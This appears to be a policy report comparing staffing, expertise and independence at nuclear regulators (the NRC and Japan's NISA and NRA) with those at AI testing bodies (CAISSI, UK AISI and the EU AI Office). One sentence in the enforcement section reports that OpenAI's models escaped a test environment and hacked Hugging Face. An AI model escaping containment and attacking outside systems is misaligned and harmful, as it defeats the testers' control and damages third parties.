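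In the same year, the NRC certified the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor before its designers had finished the digital control system. It approved the process and the criteria the finished system would have to meet, partly because any particular computer would be obsolete by the time someone built the plant. This kept the approval from going out of date, but it left the hardest technical judgements to later reviewers.

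Existing plants adopted digital protection systems slowly. Duke Energy applied in 2008 to install one at its Oconee plant in South Carolina, and the NRC approved it in 2010. The first unit began using it in 2011, fourteen years after the committee's report. The review of a similar project at Diablo Canyon in California lasted from 2011 to 2016. By then the owner had decided to close the plant, and it never installed the system. In 2018, the NRC revised its guidance so that staff could approve a system from its design without waiting for factory test results. The Waterford plant in Louisiana got approval under this guidance in 2021, about a year after applying. In 2023, the commissioners relaxed the 1993 policy to let applicants use risk analysis to decide what kind of backup they needed.

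Missing skills and unclear criteria both caused the delay, but they seem to have mattered at different times. In the 1990s the two were hard to separate, because an agency needs people who understand software before it can write good criteria for reviewing it. Skills were still scarce in 2007, ten years after the committee's report, when a GAO report listed digital instrumentation and control among the specialties likely to remain hard to fill. The GAO report also included instrumentation and control among five skill sets that made up over half the estimated effort of reviewing new reactors.

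The evidence from the later years points more towards review criteria than staffing. Between fiscal 2016 and 2021, staffing in the NRC's reactor safety programme fell by an average of 5 per cent a year, yet the Waterford review took about a fifth as long as the one at Diablo Canyon, so a larger staff can't explain the faster review. But Waterford was also an easier case because it was replacing one set of digital computers with another, so the new guidance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

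The long delay was also self-reinforcing, because plant owners were reluctant to be the first to go through an uncertain review, which left the NRC's staff with few applications to learn from. The agency could tolerate this because the plants kept running on analogue equipment that it already understood. A body that tests AI models has no older version of the technology to rely on while it works out its criteria.

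### Advanced reactors

Many of the reactor designs now before the NRC use helium, molten salt or liquid metal instead of water as a coolant. GAO found that by fiscal 2023 the division that would review them was 57 people short, after allowing for expected departures and future work. NRC officials and most of the 17 outside people and groups that GAO interviewed said the agency had trouble hiring and keeping the staff it needed. Nearly all the reactor developers GAO interviewed had hired former NRC employees to help with their applications. These employees can help companies write better applications, but the agency can no longer use their knowledge to check the companies' claims.

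The NRC offered bonuses to recruits but had never measured whether the bonuses worked. In written testimony to a House committee, its chairman, Christopher Hanson (2023), said that the agency had hired more than 250 people in 2022 and that a third of its staff could retire.

Unclear criteria again caused some of the difficulty. In 2020, the NRC accepted for review an incomplete application from Oklo, a company developing a very small reactor, as a rare exception for a novel design. The application lacked so much information that staff couldn't set a reliable schedule, and the agency denied it in January 2022. GAO found that the NRC's guidance didn't tell staff how to schedule the review of an incomplete application. More reviewers would not have supplied the missing information, although people who knew the technology might have recognised the gaps sooner.

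The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), a US group that supports advanced reactors, blamed slow licensing partly on the NRC's trouble in hiring, training and keeping qualified people. It also thought staff were not accountable enough for the length and depth of their reviews. Both complaints influenced the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The act gave the NRC more direct-hire authority, which lets it appoint people without the usual competitive ranking. The act also required a new mission statement saying that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

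### The departures of 2025 and 2026

Less than a year after Congress made hiring easier, the NRC was barely hiring. In March 2025, its chairman, David Wright, said he would let the agency shrink by not replacing everyone who left, while moving resources into licensing, as Camacho reported in *Nuclear regulators signal shift to vigorous licensing* (2025). At the time, the NRC had 22 active or planned applications for advanced reactors and expected as many as 15 more.

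Government-wide policies had a larger effect. The Trump administration froze hiring and introduced a *deferred resignation* scheme, which let federal employees agree to leave but stay on the payroll for some months. According to the NRC's June 2025 briefing, 187 employees had left since October 2024 and another 109 were due to leave under the scheme by the end of 2025. The freeze allowed exceptions for critical jobs, but the agency's most senior manager or the commissioners had to approve each one. By early June, the NRC had advertised three vacancies.

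On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. It can't have caused many of those 187 departures, because the count ended on 3 June. The order required the agency to reorganise, cut staff outside reactor licensing, and revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months. The NRC has since started more than 25 sets of rule changes, so a shrinking staff has had to rewrite the rules while still applying them.

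In 2025, more than 400 people left the NRC and 63 joined, according to Greenwald (2026), who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. Many of those who left were senior employees with more than ten years at the agency. The vacated posts included general counsel and executive director for operations, the head of the agency's staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the Senate in May 2026 that 510 people had left and 59 had joined in 16 months, Bloomberg Government reported. His count of hires is slightly lower than Greenwald's even though it covers a longer period, probably because it left out temporary staff.

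By a rough calculation, the hiring freeze and the extra departures reduced the NRC's headcount by similar amounts in 2025. The agency began the year with about 2,800 full-time equivalents. At fiscal 2024's exit rate of 7.6 per cent, it would have lost about 210 people anyway, so the policies of 2025 may account for roughly 190 of the departures. Its June 2025 figures imply that it hired about 277 people in fiscal 2024. If it had kept hiring at that rate, about 210 more people would have joined in 2025 than did. The extra departures probably reduced expertise more than the freeze did, because new recruits would still have been in training.

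The table shows this loss alongside the earlier changes. The figures for 2002 and 2006 come from GAO's 2007 report, those for 2010 to 2017 from FEDweek's summary, and the last two from the Freedom Bunker article discussed earlier.

| Date | Employees | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | 2,928 | |
| September 2006 | 3,347 | Hiring for expected reactors |
| 2010 to 2013 | About 4,000 | Hiring for expected reactors |
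| Early 2017 | About 3,400 | Fewer applications, Project Aim |
| July 2024 | 2,957 | Lower budgets for reactor safety |
| June 2026 | 2,477 | Hiring freeze, resignation scheme and retirements |

On 4 February 2026, the NRC began the reorganisation required by the order, and it planned to finish by 30 September. The plans include an Office of Advanced Reactors to license new designs. At the agency's annual conference in March, Wright praised employees for modernising their work, while Crowell said the agency was still recovering from its losses and "can use more capacity", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Addressing staffing needs pivotal in achieving NRC mission, commissioners say* (2026). Crowell called this a gut instinct, based on talking to employees and seeing their stress.

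### A faster regulator or a weaker one

Executive Order 14300 accuses the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks. On this view, many of the agency's reviews go deeper than safety requires, so it can lose staff without becoming less safe if it drops the unnecessary work. History partly supports this argument. Inspectors in the 1990s spent time on minor violations, and the reform of 2000 made their work more useful. Longstreth and colleagues also report recent gains. The NRC finished the technical review for TerraPower's reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months, nine months early and 11 per cent under budget. For licence changes such as increases in a reactor's power, review schedules are 40 per cent shorter and reviews take 45 per cent less effort, according to early data.

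Many supporters of reform think the NRC has lost too many staff. Longstreth and colleagues support several of the order's aims but argue that the agency needs more experts, because they expect a sharp rise in applications, many of them for new designs. Greenwald also wants reform but warns that new staff may not have learned enough from the people who left. These reformers disagree with the administration mainly about whether the agency can work faster with fewer experts. Reviewers need experience to recognise which parts of an application are safe to skip, so an agency that wants shorter reviews may depend more on its senior staff.

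The critics' other concern is independence. In 2025, President Trump dismissed Hanson, who was still a commissioner, although Greenwald notes that the law protects commissioners from dismissal without cause. A separate executive order gave the White House's regulatory review office a say over the NRC's rules for the first time. The NRC can no longer publish draft rules before that office has reviewed them, or the commissioners' votes on the drafts. This also affects expertise, because political changes to a rule are easier to spot when technical staff write it and outsiders can read each version. Greenwald points out that the White House office has no specialists in NRC rules. Supporters of the order reply that an elected president should be able to direct an agency that has been slow to change. Senator Shelley Moore Capito has said that the order's deadlines complement the ADVANCE Act.

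So far, the NRC's own performance figures show no decline. Its NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to September 2025 gives these results for reviews of changes at operating reactors:

| Fiscal year | Finished on time | Average share of allotted time used | Finished within estimated resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 99% | 82% | 97% |
| 2023 | 99% | 98% | 94% |
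| 2024 | 99% | 92% | 92% |
| 2025 | 99% | 87% | 98% |

These figures can't settle the argument. Fiscal 2025 ended in September, before the last of the deferred resignations, and many reviews that finished that year had started when the NRC had more staff. The NRC also changed its deadlines in May 2025. A score that stays at 99 per cent in good years and bad ones provides little information, like a saturated AI test. Most importantly, none of the three measures shows whether a reviewer missed anything.

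Inspections are even harder to judge. The same report concludes that all operating plants are running safely. But in June 2025 the staff proposed changes to the Reactor Oversight Process, partly to reduce the burden on plants, as the order requires. If inspectors check fewer things, they will probably report fewer problems, even if the plants are no safer.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Before March 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Like most Japanese civil servants, NISA's officials changed jobs every few years, often moving between the agency and other parts of the ministry. This rotation produced good administrators, but few stayed long enough to master reactor safety. From 2003, NISA relied on a separate support body, the Japan Nuclear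 Energy Safety Organization (JNES), for much of its technical analysis.

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, causing three reactors to melt down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa to investigate. In July 2012, the commission reported that the accident was "man-made". It found that the regulators lacked the expertise to supervise the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and that the industry had used its greater knowledge to delay or weaken new rules.

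One of the commission's examples is from the early 1990s, when a second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power. That body asked the plant operators, who would have had to pay for the protection, to write an explanation of why they didn't need it.

But according to the commission, NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi. NISA neither made TEPCO act nor checked that it had. Better engineers might have pressed harder, but they would still have worked for a ministry that wanted the reactors to run.

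Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012, outside the economy ministry. To break the old career pattern, the law barred staff who join the regulator from returning to the parts of government that promote nuclear power, with exceptions allowed during the first five years. This no-return rule gives officials a reason to build a career in safety, since they can't expect a promotion from their former ministry. It may also deter good people who don't want to rule out other jobs.

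The NRA absorbed JNES and its roughly 400 technical staff in March 2014, so the people who did the calculations now worked in the same organisation as those who made the decisions. Its staff still weren't experts in everything the new safety rules covered. In January 2016, a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found the NRA independent and transparent, but recommended that it attract more competent and experienced staff and develop their skills through training, research and work with other countries. The team also urged Japan to give inspectors more freedom. Japan changed the law, and a new inspection system, influenced by the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, started in April 2020. An IAEA follow-up mission earlier that year found good progress.

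IAEA reviews are useful evidence of whether a regulator has sound procedures, but a team that visits for a week or two can't easily tell whether officials will stand up to a powerful company. In 2007, another IAEA team reviewed NISA and found that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety, though the team wanted a clearer division of roles between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission.

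The no-return rule also has limits, because it restricts where officials can work next but they can still talk to their former colleagues. In December 2022, the NRA acknowledged that its staff had met privately with economy ministry officials to discuss longer operating lives for reactors, before its commissioners took up the question in public.

### Retirement, workload, pay and politics

Regulators can predict how many staff will become eligible to retire, but not when they will leave. In 2007, GAO expected a third of the NRC's staff to be eligible to retire by 2010, and Hanson gave the same figure in 2023. Many eligible people evidently stayed for years. Most of those who recently left were retiring, but the resignation scheme and the pressure for reform probably persuaded some of them to go when they did, an effect of policy that retirement records don't show.

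When their workload falls, regulators lose staff more slowly and managers have time to plan. But managers may cut the specialists with the least to do, who may be the ones they need when the work returns, as happened with the NRC's new-reactor staff after 2016. A shortage of work can also leave the remaining specialists with too little practice, as it did before 2010, when reviewers had few digital upgrades to review.

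Pay is the cause with the weakest evidence. Developers can pay more than the NRC and have hired its former staff. But GAO based its findings on a small number of interviews, and the NRC never tested whether its bonuses made a difference.

Political decisions can change a regulator's staffing fastest because they can stop hiring and speed up departures at the same time. They don't always do harm. Domenici's threat in 1998 led to better inspections, and Japan's parliament created a more independent regulator after 2011. In both cases, politicians demanded changes in how the regulator worked, and it kept most of its people or gained more. In 2025, by contrast, the NRC lost experienced staff before it had finished designing the methods meant to replace their work.

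The American and Japanese cases both show that expertise is of little use to a regulator that can't act on it. The AEC overruled its advisers on Fermi 1, and NISA did nothing about a flood risk it knew of. Independence isn't enough either, since the NRA still needed more experienced staff more than three years after it left the economy ministry. The two countries differ over where the experts should work. Japan moved its support body inside the regulator so that officials would no longer depend on another organisation's judgement. In 2007, the NRC planned to give contractors a third of its new-reactor reviews. This helped when the applications disappeared, because it is easier to end contracts than to cut permanent staff.

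## The government bodies that test and regulate AI models

The oldest government body that tests AI models was set up in 2023, so none of these bodies has a staffing record long enough to compare with the NRC's. They publish little about their workforces, and press counts of the same team differ by a few people. The table shows CAISSI, UK AISI and the European Commission's AI Office as of November 2026, with dates for older figures. "Official" means the information comes from the body's own website, "reported" means it comes from journalists or from officials who spoke to them, and "estimate" means it was calculated as explained below.

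| | CAISSI | UK AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | No published figure | Over 100 (official, June 2026) | No separate figure; 38 people in the AI safety unit (reported, July 2026) |
| Total staff | At most about 40 on its own budget (estimate) | About 250 (reported, August 2025) | 145 (reported, July 2026) |
| Budget | $10 million a year (reported) | £66 million a year (official, June 2026) | €46.5 million at launch (reported) |
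| Head | Arvind Raman, acting (reported) | Adam Beaumont, interim (official, June 2026) | Lucilla Sioli (reported, July 2026) |
| Known departures | Two directors since April 2026 (reported) | Chief scientist, between June and November 2026 (official) | At least two staff members in 2025 (reported) |

UK AISI has the most technical staff of the three bodies. The EU AI Office is the only one that can fine developers, but it has far fewer people to examine the same models.

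### CAISSI's money and tasks

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. ABC News puts this at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. That budget of £66 million is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, so the ratio is closer to one-ninth.

The centre does not publish its headcount. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Guest researchers and staff on loan could raise the total, because someone else may pay them.

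CAISSI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has many duties for its small staff. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, for agent security, measurement in real workplaces, chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, general assessment of the newest models, and partnerships. President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the centre seventeen tasks, so a staff of 40 would have two or three people for each. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* adds the diplomatic job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

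At the end of 2025, NIST promised in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* to engage "a wide range of AI experts" over the following months, as employees or guest researchers. By the autumn of 2026, NIST's careers page described all six of the centre's teams as "not hiring at this time", though one still took research fellows through the National Academies. ABC News reports that people have left the centre, and it can't replace them while it isn't hiring.

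### Two names and three heads

When the AI Safety Institute was renamed in 2025, its emphasis also changed. NIST (2025) told its advisers that the institute would become industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI systems. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift from safety towards standards and innovation. The body was renamed again in 2026, after Trump decided in September to call AI "super intelligence". This second renaming seems to have changed the work less, since NIST says that the earlier tasks still apply.

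The leadership changes probably did more harm. In April 2026, the administration hired Collin Burns, an AI researcher, as director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. He still held both jobs in November.

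Raman has a strong technical background, but he has a much larger institute to run. At CAISI, someone has to negotiate access to each new model and decide which risks its small staff should examine first. Frequent changes in leadership make this harder and may put off researchers who want to know whom they would work for.

### Closer to the White House

Officially, CAISSI reports to the director of NIST. In October 2026, CNA carried a Reuters summary of an article in The Information, a technology news site, which said the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The article also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick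 had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account doesn't contradict NIST's, because an informal arrangement could exist alongside the official reporting line. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

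Critics fear that political staff could now change or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should make AI policy. Another view is that a tiny unit inside a standards agency has little influence, and that a place near the president could bring it attention and money. In October, Trump said the new Super Intelligence Force, led by his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, would coordinate federal work on AI and report directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

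Some evidence supports the second reading. Kratsios told a House committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". But its budget was still $10 million in November, so the greater influence had not yet led to more funding.

CAISSI has stopped publishing its assessments, which is the evidence for the first reading. Congress began asking why in August. In November, the centre's main page still featured a test of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The centre stopped publishing before the reported plan to move officials, so the plan can't have been the cause, though Kratsios and Cairncross may already have been involved in running the centre. Outsiders can no longer check whether anyone has softened a finding, and they have the same problem with the NRC's unpublished draft rules.

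Secrecy also makes expertise harder to maintain. Outside scientists can't point out errors in a test they haven't seen, and researchers who expect to return to a university or company need publications from their years in government. UK AISI lists opportunities to publish among the benefits of working there.

### H.R. 9363

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, that would give CAISSI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte believes the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISSI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

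As of late July, the bill had passed the committee but not the full House. Bills of this kind usually authorise spending without providing the money, so even if the bill becomes law, Congress will probably have to approve the funding separately.

By the estimate above, $20 million would pay for about 80 people and $100 million for about 400, again leaving nothing for computing. Kratsios told the committee that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and he wants to bring them in for "tours of duty". A larger budget would therefore help only as fast as the centre could recruit.

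### How Britain built UK AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. By August 2025, it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In June 2026, its website listed more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, reports "roughly 100 employees", which probably counts only the technical staff.

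Reports of its funding vary more because they cover different periods. It began with £100 million, according to Transformer. Mint's *AI oversight* says the government gave it £240 million in 2025, which would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year. The New York Times puts its government funding at £360 million, probably a total over several years. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. Spread over four years, for example, that would raise the annual budget by nearly half.

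Funding was only one reason for the speed. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that its founders had set it up like "great startups within government", free from much of the usual bureaucracy. It could pay more than ordinary civil service posts and hire people of almost any nationality for technical work. It also tried "Class Approvals", which speed up specialist hiring while keeping interviews and oversight, according to Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

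The work also attracted people. Technical staff work on unreleased models and have priority access to computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, who probably made it easier to hire others. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco and leads its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

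Having no law to enforce also helped, because it let many of its staff concentrate on advanced models, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, pointed out in 2025. A regulator has to spend part of its payroll on people who do legal work, write guidance and correspond with companies, so copying the British hiring rules would not give the AI Office the same share of researchers.

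Some civil service rules still apply. Wallich says that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can make rare technical talent harder to recognise. Security clearance is another obstacle. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, intermediate clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level at least ten. An expert the institute hires from abroad may therefore be unable to contribute to classified discussions for years.

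Several senior people have also left their roles. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within the parent department, and Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Leung, the chief technology officer, has also advised the prime minister on AI since August 2025. The institute's website listed Irving as chief scientist in June 2026, and its careers page listed Irving as "former chief scientist" in November. That page also lists Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director.

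The institute's website gives no turnover figure, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly staff leave. But the technical staff grew only from about 90 to just over 100 in the ten months to June 2026, so the fastest growth seems to be over. In November, the careers page listed no open technical roles, though the institute may have been between hiring rounds, since the new funding had only just arrived.

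### Counting the AI Office

Press reports in the summer of 2026 put the AI Office's staff at 145, 38, 37, 36 or 35, and several added that it was about to gain 38 more. Most of these numbers are compatible. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports the most complete count, which a Commission official gave in July. The office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

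The AI safety team, known in the Commission as unit A3, oversees the most capable models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its size at 36 people, and *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article from tportal based on Politico's reporting, puts it at 37. In September, the New York Times reported about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). All of these people are among the 145, and the counts probably differ slightly because they were made on different dates. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, said that "only about 35 people work on enforcement", which could refer to either team.

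AP reported at the end of July that the EU "is now expanding" the AI Office by 38 people. These posts are separate from the safety team, which also happens to have 38 people. Soares explains that the Commission had proposed the posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so they don't count as staff yet. They would bring the office to 183 people if nobody left. In late 2025, the Commission planned to add 53 staff, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

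Two sources give a figure of 160 staff, but for different groups. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to expand the enforcement team from 36 to 160 by 2030. This Czech article is a second-hand account, so its figure is less certain than the Commission's own. Transformer's 2025 article uses 160 for the whole office, which then had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year.

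It missed that target, with only 145 people the following July. Its growth has also slowed. In December 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) put its staff at about 85, with about 30 working on the AI Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people on the Act within a year. The office gained about 40 staff in the next nine months and about 20 in the ten after that. At the more recent pace of two a month, filling the 38 new posts would take more than a year and a half.

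The safety unit would have to gain about 28 people a year to reach 160 by the end of 2030, while the whole office has recently been gaining about 24. The think tanks are therefore asking for faster hiring as much as for money. The Commission requires EU citizenship, faces pressure to balance nationalities, and takes several months to hire. Uuk told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. At least two members of the office moved to UK AISI in 2025, though Friederike Grosse-Holz had come to Brussels from there.

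### Who runs enforcement in Brussels

Unit A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the whole office, ran it in the meantime. In January 2026, the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience. He has worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and innovation funding but has no direct experience of AI safety.

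His career somewhat resembles those of the Japanese officials who moved between posts before Fukushima, but he has specialists working for him. Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety, came from Google in Zurich. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, was the unit's first member. Wout Schellaert, who had done safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 and has since left. The Commission doesn't name most of the unit's staff, so outsiders can't judge which specialties it lacks.

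A unit this size has to choose its cases. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* quotes Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warns against letting headlines steer the unit towards hacking and loss of control at the expense of other risks. Both positions are reasonable, but the number of experts limits how far the Commission can satisfy both. If only two people in the unit understood cyber evaluations, for example, one major incident could occupy them for months.

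The first months of enforcement have been cautious. The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August. By late November, it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Voss complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

Regulators face some legal obstacles that more staff would not remove. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The New York Times found it hard to say whether the AI Act covered the breach, since the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Lawyers and legislators will have to settle that question, though technical staff could tell them how dangerous such testing is.

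### Agencies that regulate products containing AI

CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Office deal mainly with general-purpose models. Older regulators deal with AI in products they already oversee. Two of these, both American regulators, lost some of their AI specialists in early 2025.

By February 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, had authorised about 1,000 that used AI. That month, the Trump administration dismissed thousands of federal employees on probation, most of whom had joined or changed posts within the past year or two. They included reviewers at the FDA's device centre, some of whom worked on AI. Device makers protested, partly because their fees help to pay for reviews and they feared delays. Within about ten days, the agency asked many of the device staff to come back. In late March, the health department announced a further cut of about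 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it would spare reviewers and inspectors, but the exemption did not protect all the policy and support staff on whom reviewers rely.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. ABC News contrasts this role with the voluntary testing of AI models. The agency also investigates automated driving, and set up a small office for that work in 2023. According to press reports, the February dismissals removed about 4 per cent of the agency's staff but nearly half of the automation office, a team of about seven. Critics saw a conflict of interest, because Elon Musk was then the public face of the government's cost-cutting and the agency was investigating his company Tesla. But a new office has mostly new staff, so dismissing people on probation could have produced the same result without any intention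 to help Tesla.

In March 2025, a federal judge ordered many departments, including health and transport, to reinstate their probationary employees. An appeals court suspended the order in April, which left the employees' jobs uncertain again. Some will have found other work in the meantime.

Dismissing probationary staff removes the newest recruits, who in AI often have the most up-to-date knowledge. The NRC, by contrast, lost mainly senior people.

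### State agencies

States have given new AI duties to agencies that exist for other purposes. California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. From 2027, the Department of Technology must advise legislators each year on whether to update the law's definitions.

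None of these jobs requires California to test a model, but emergency staff need to know enough to notice when a developer's report leaves out important information. The Department of Technology has to follow the field closely enough to say when a definition is obsolete. The law divides the work among the three agencies, although a few specialists could serve all of them.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, creates a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The department supervises banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules on them since 2017, so it already knows how to question companies about technical failures. It will still need people who understand how developers train and test AI models, whom CAISI and the AI Office have struggled to hire.

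The Illinois Department of Human Rights enforces one of the state's AI laws, which since January 2026 has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against job applicants or workers. An investigator mainly needs to compare how an employer treats different groups of people, and the statistical methods for that are the same whichever AI system the employer buys.

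## Recruitment, pay and funding

By 30 June 2026, three-quarters of the way through its fiscal year, the NRC had spent 52 per cent of its budget of about $1 billion, according to its report for that quarter. Bills arrive late and the total includes money carried over from earlier years, so the real underspend is probably smaller. But the agency also expected to end the year well short of its budgeted staff. By contrast, CAISSI's $10 million budget would be too small even if every candidate accepted a job. A regulator cannot fill a post without money, permission to hire and someone willing to take the job.

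### From an approved post to the first day

To hire another engineer, a manager first needs funding for the post and permission to fill it. Both can still be uncertain after the job is advertised. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 enforcement jobs, probably the 38 extra posts awaiting approval in the EU's 2027 budget. The Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment if the funding was not approved. Applications closed on 8 September 2026 for jobs starting at various times in 2027, so a successful candidate could wait anywhere from four months to more than fifteen before starting.

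The agency then grades the post, which sets the pay range and the experience a candidate must have. These requirements can fit a job awkwardly, as in NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a CAISI vacancy for someone to evaluate new AI models. NIST classed the job as information technology work. Candidates had to show experience of four general skills, including customer service, and at least a year of specialised work at a set level. They could not use their education to qualify, though research done during a doctorate might count because NIST accepts unpaid work as experience.

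Vacancies stay open for a few weeks. CAISI took applications for this job from 3 to 23 February. An earlier vacancy for a research scientist ran from 4 to 29 December 2025, but NIST did not publish its own notice, *Apply on USAJobs*, until 19 December, so people who learned of the job there had ten days over Christmas to apply. For both jobs, NIST would not read past the second page of a résumé, which saves hiring managers time but leaves scientists with many publications little room to list them.

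The AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office assess candidates very differently. For a post studying AI models used in biology, the Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* sets out a written application, a screening interview, a take-home technical exercise, an interview about that exercise, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. Applicants to the AI Office first fill in a form, which recruiters store in a database. When a post becomes vacant, recruiters search the database and may invite the best matches to an interview or to a computer-based multiple-choice test that all contract staff must pass. The British process asks more of candidates but tests the work they would do, whereas an expert in attacking AI models might reasonably see little connection between the Commission's multiple-choice test and the job.

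An offer from CAISI may come with a trial year. The job then ends automatically unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". Someone leaving a secure company job has to weigh that risk along with the lower pay.

Conflict-of-interest checks are harder for people from AI companies than for most recruits because the companies pay partly in shares. An official who keeps the shares has a personal stake in the test results, so a recruit may have to sell them or avoid work involving the developer they know best. CAISSI's recruits must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and again every year. Because the form can arrive after a recruit has started, it would be sensible for a manager to raise the subject before making an offer.

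Security clearance requirements exclude some candidates. UK AISI's biology post requires the highest level of vetting and the ten years' residence in Britain that usually goes with it. For the intermediate level, the same advertisement lists five years as normal, while the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists two or more. For a cyber post in February 2026, NIST required a current top-secret clearance with access to intelligence material. This avoids the wait for vetting but limits the field to people who already work in or near national security, few of whom will have trained a large AI model.

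Of these bodies, only the NRC has a measured hiring time on the public record, an average of 137 days in 2024. If 15 per cent of the good candidates still waiting took another job each month, about 65 per cent would still be available after 80 days, the federal target, but only 48 per cent after 137 days. The agency would lose the most sought-after people first, because they get other offers soonest.

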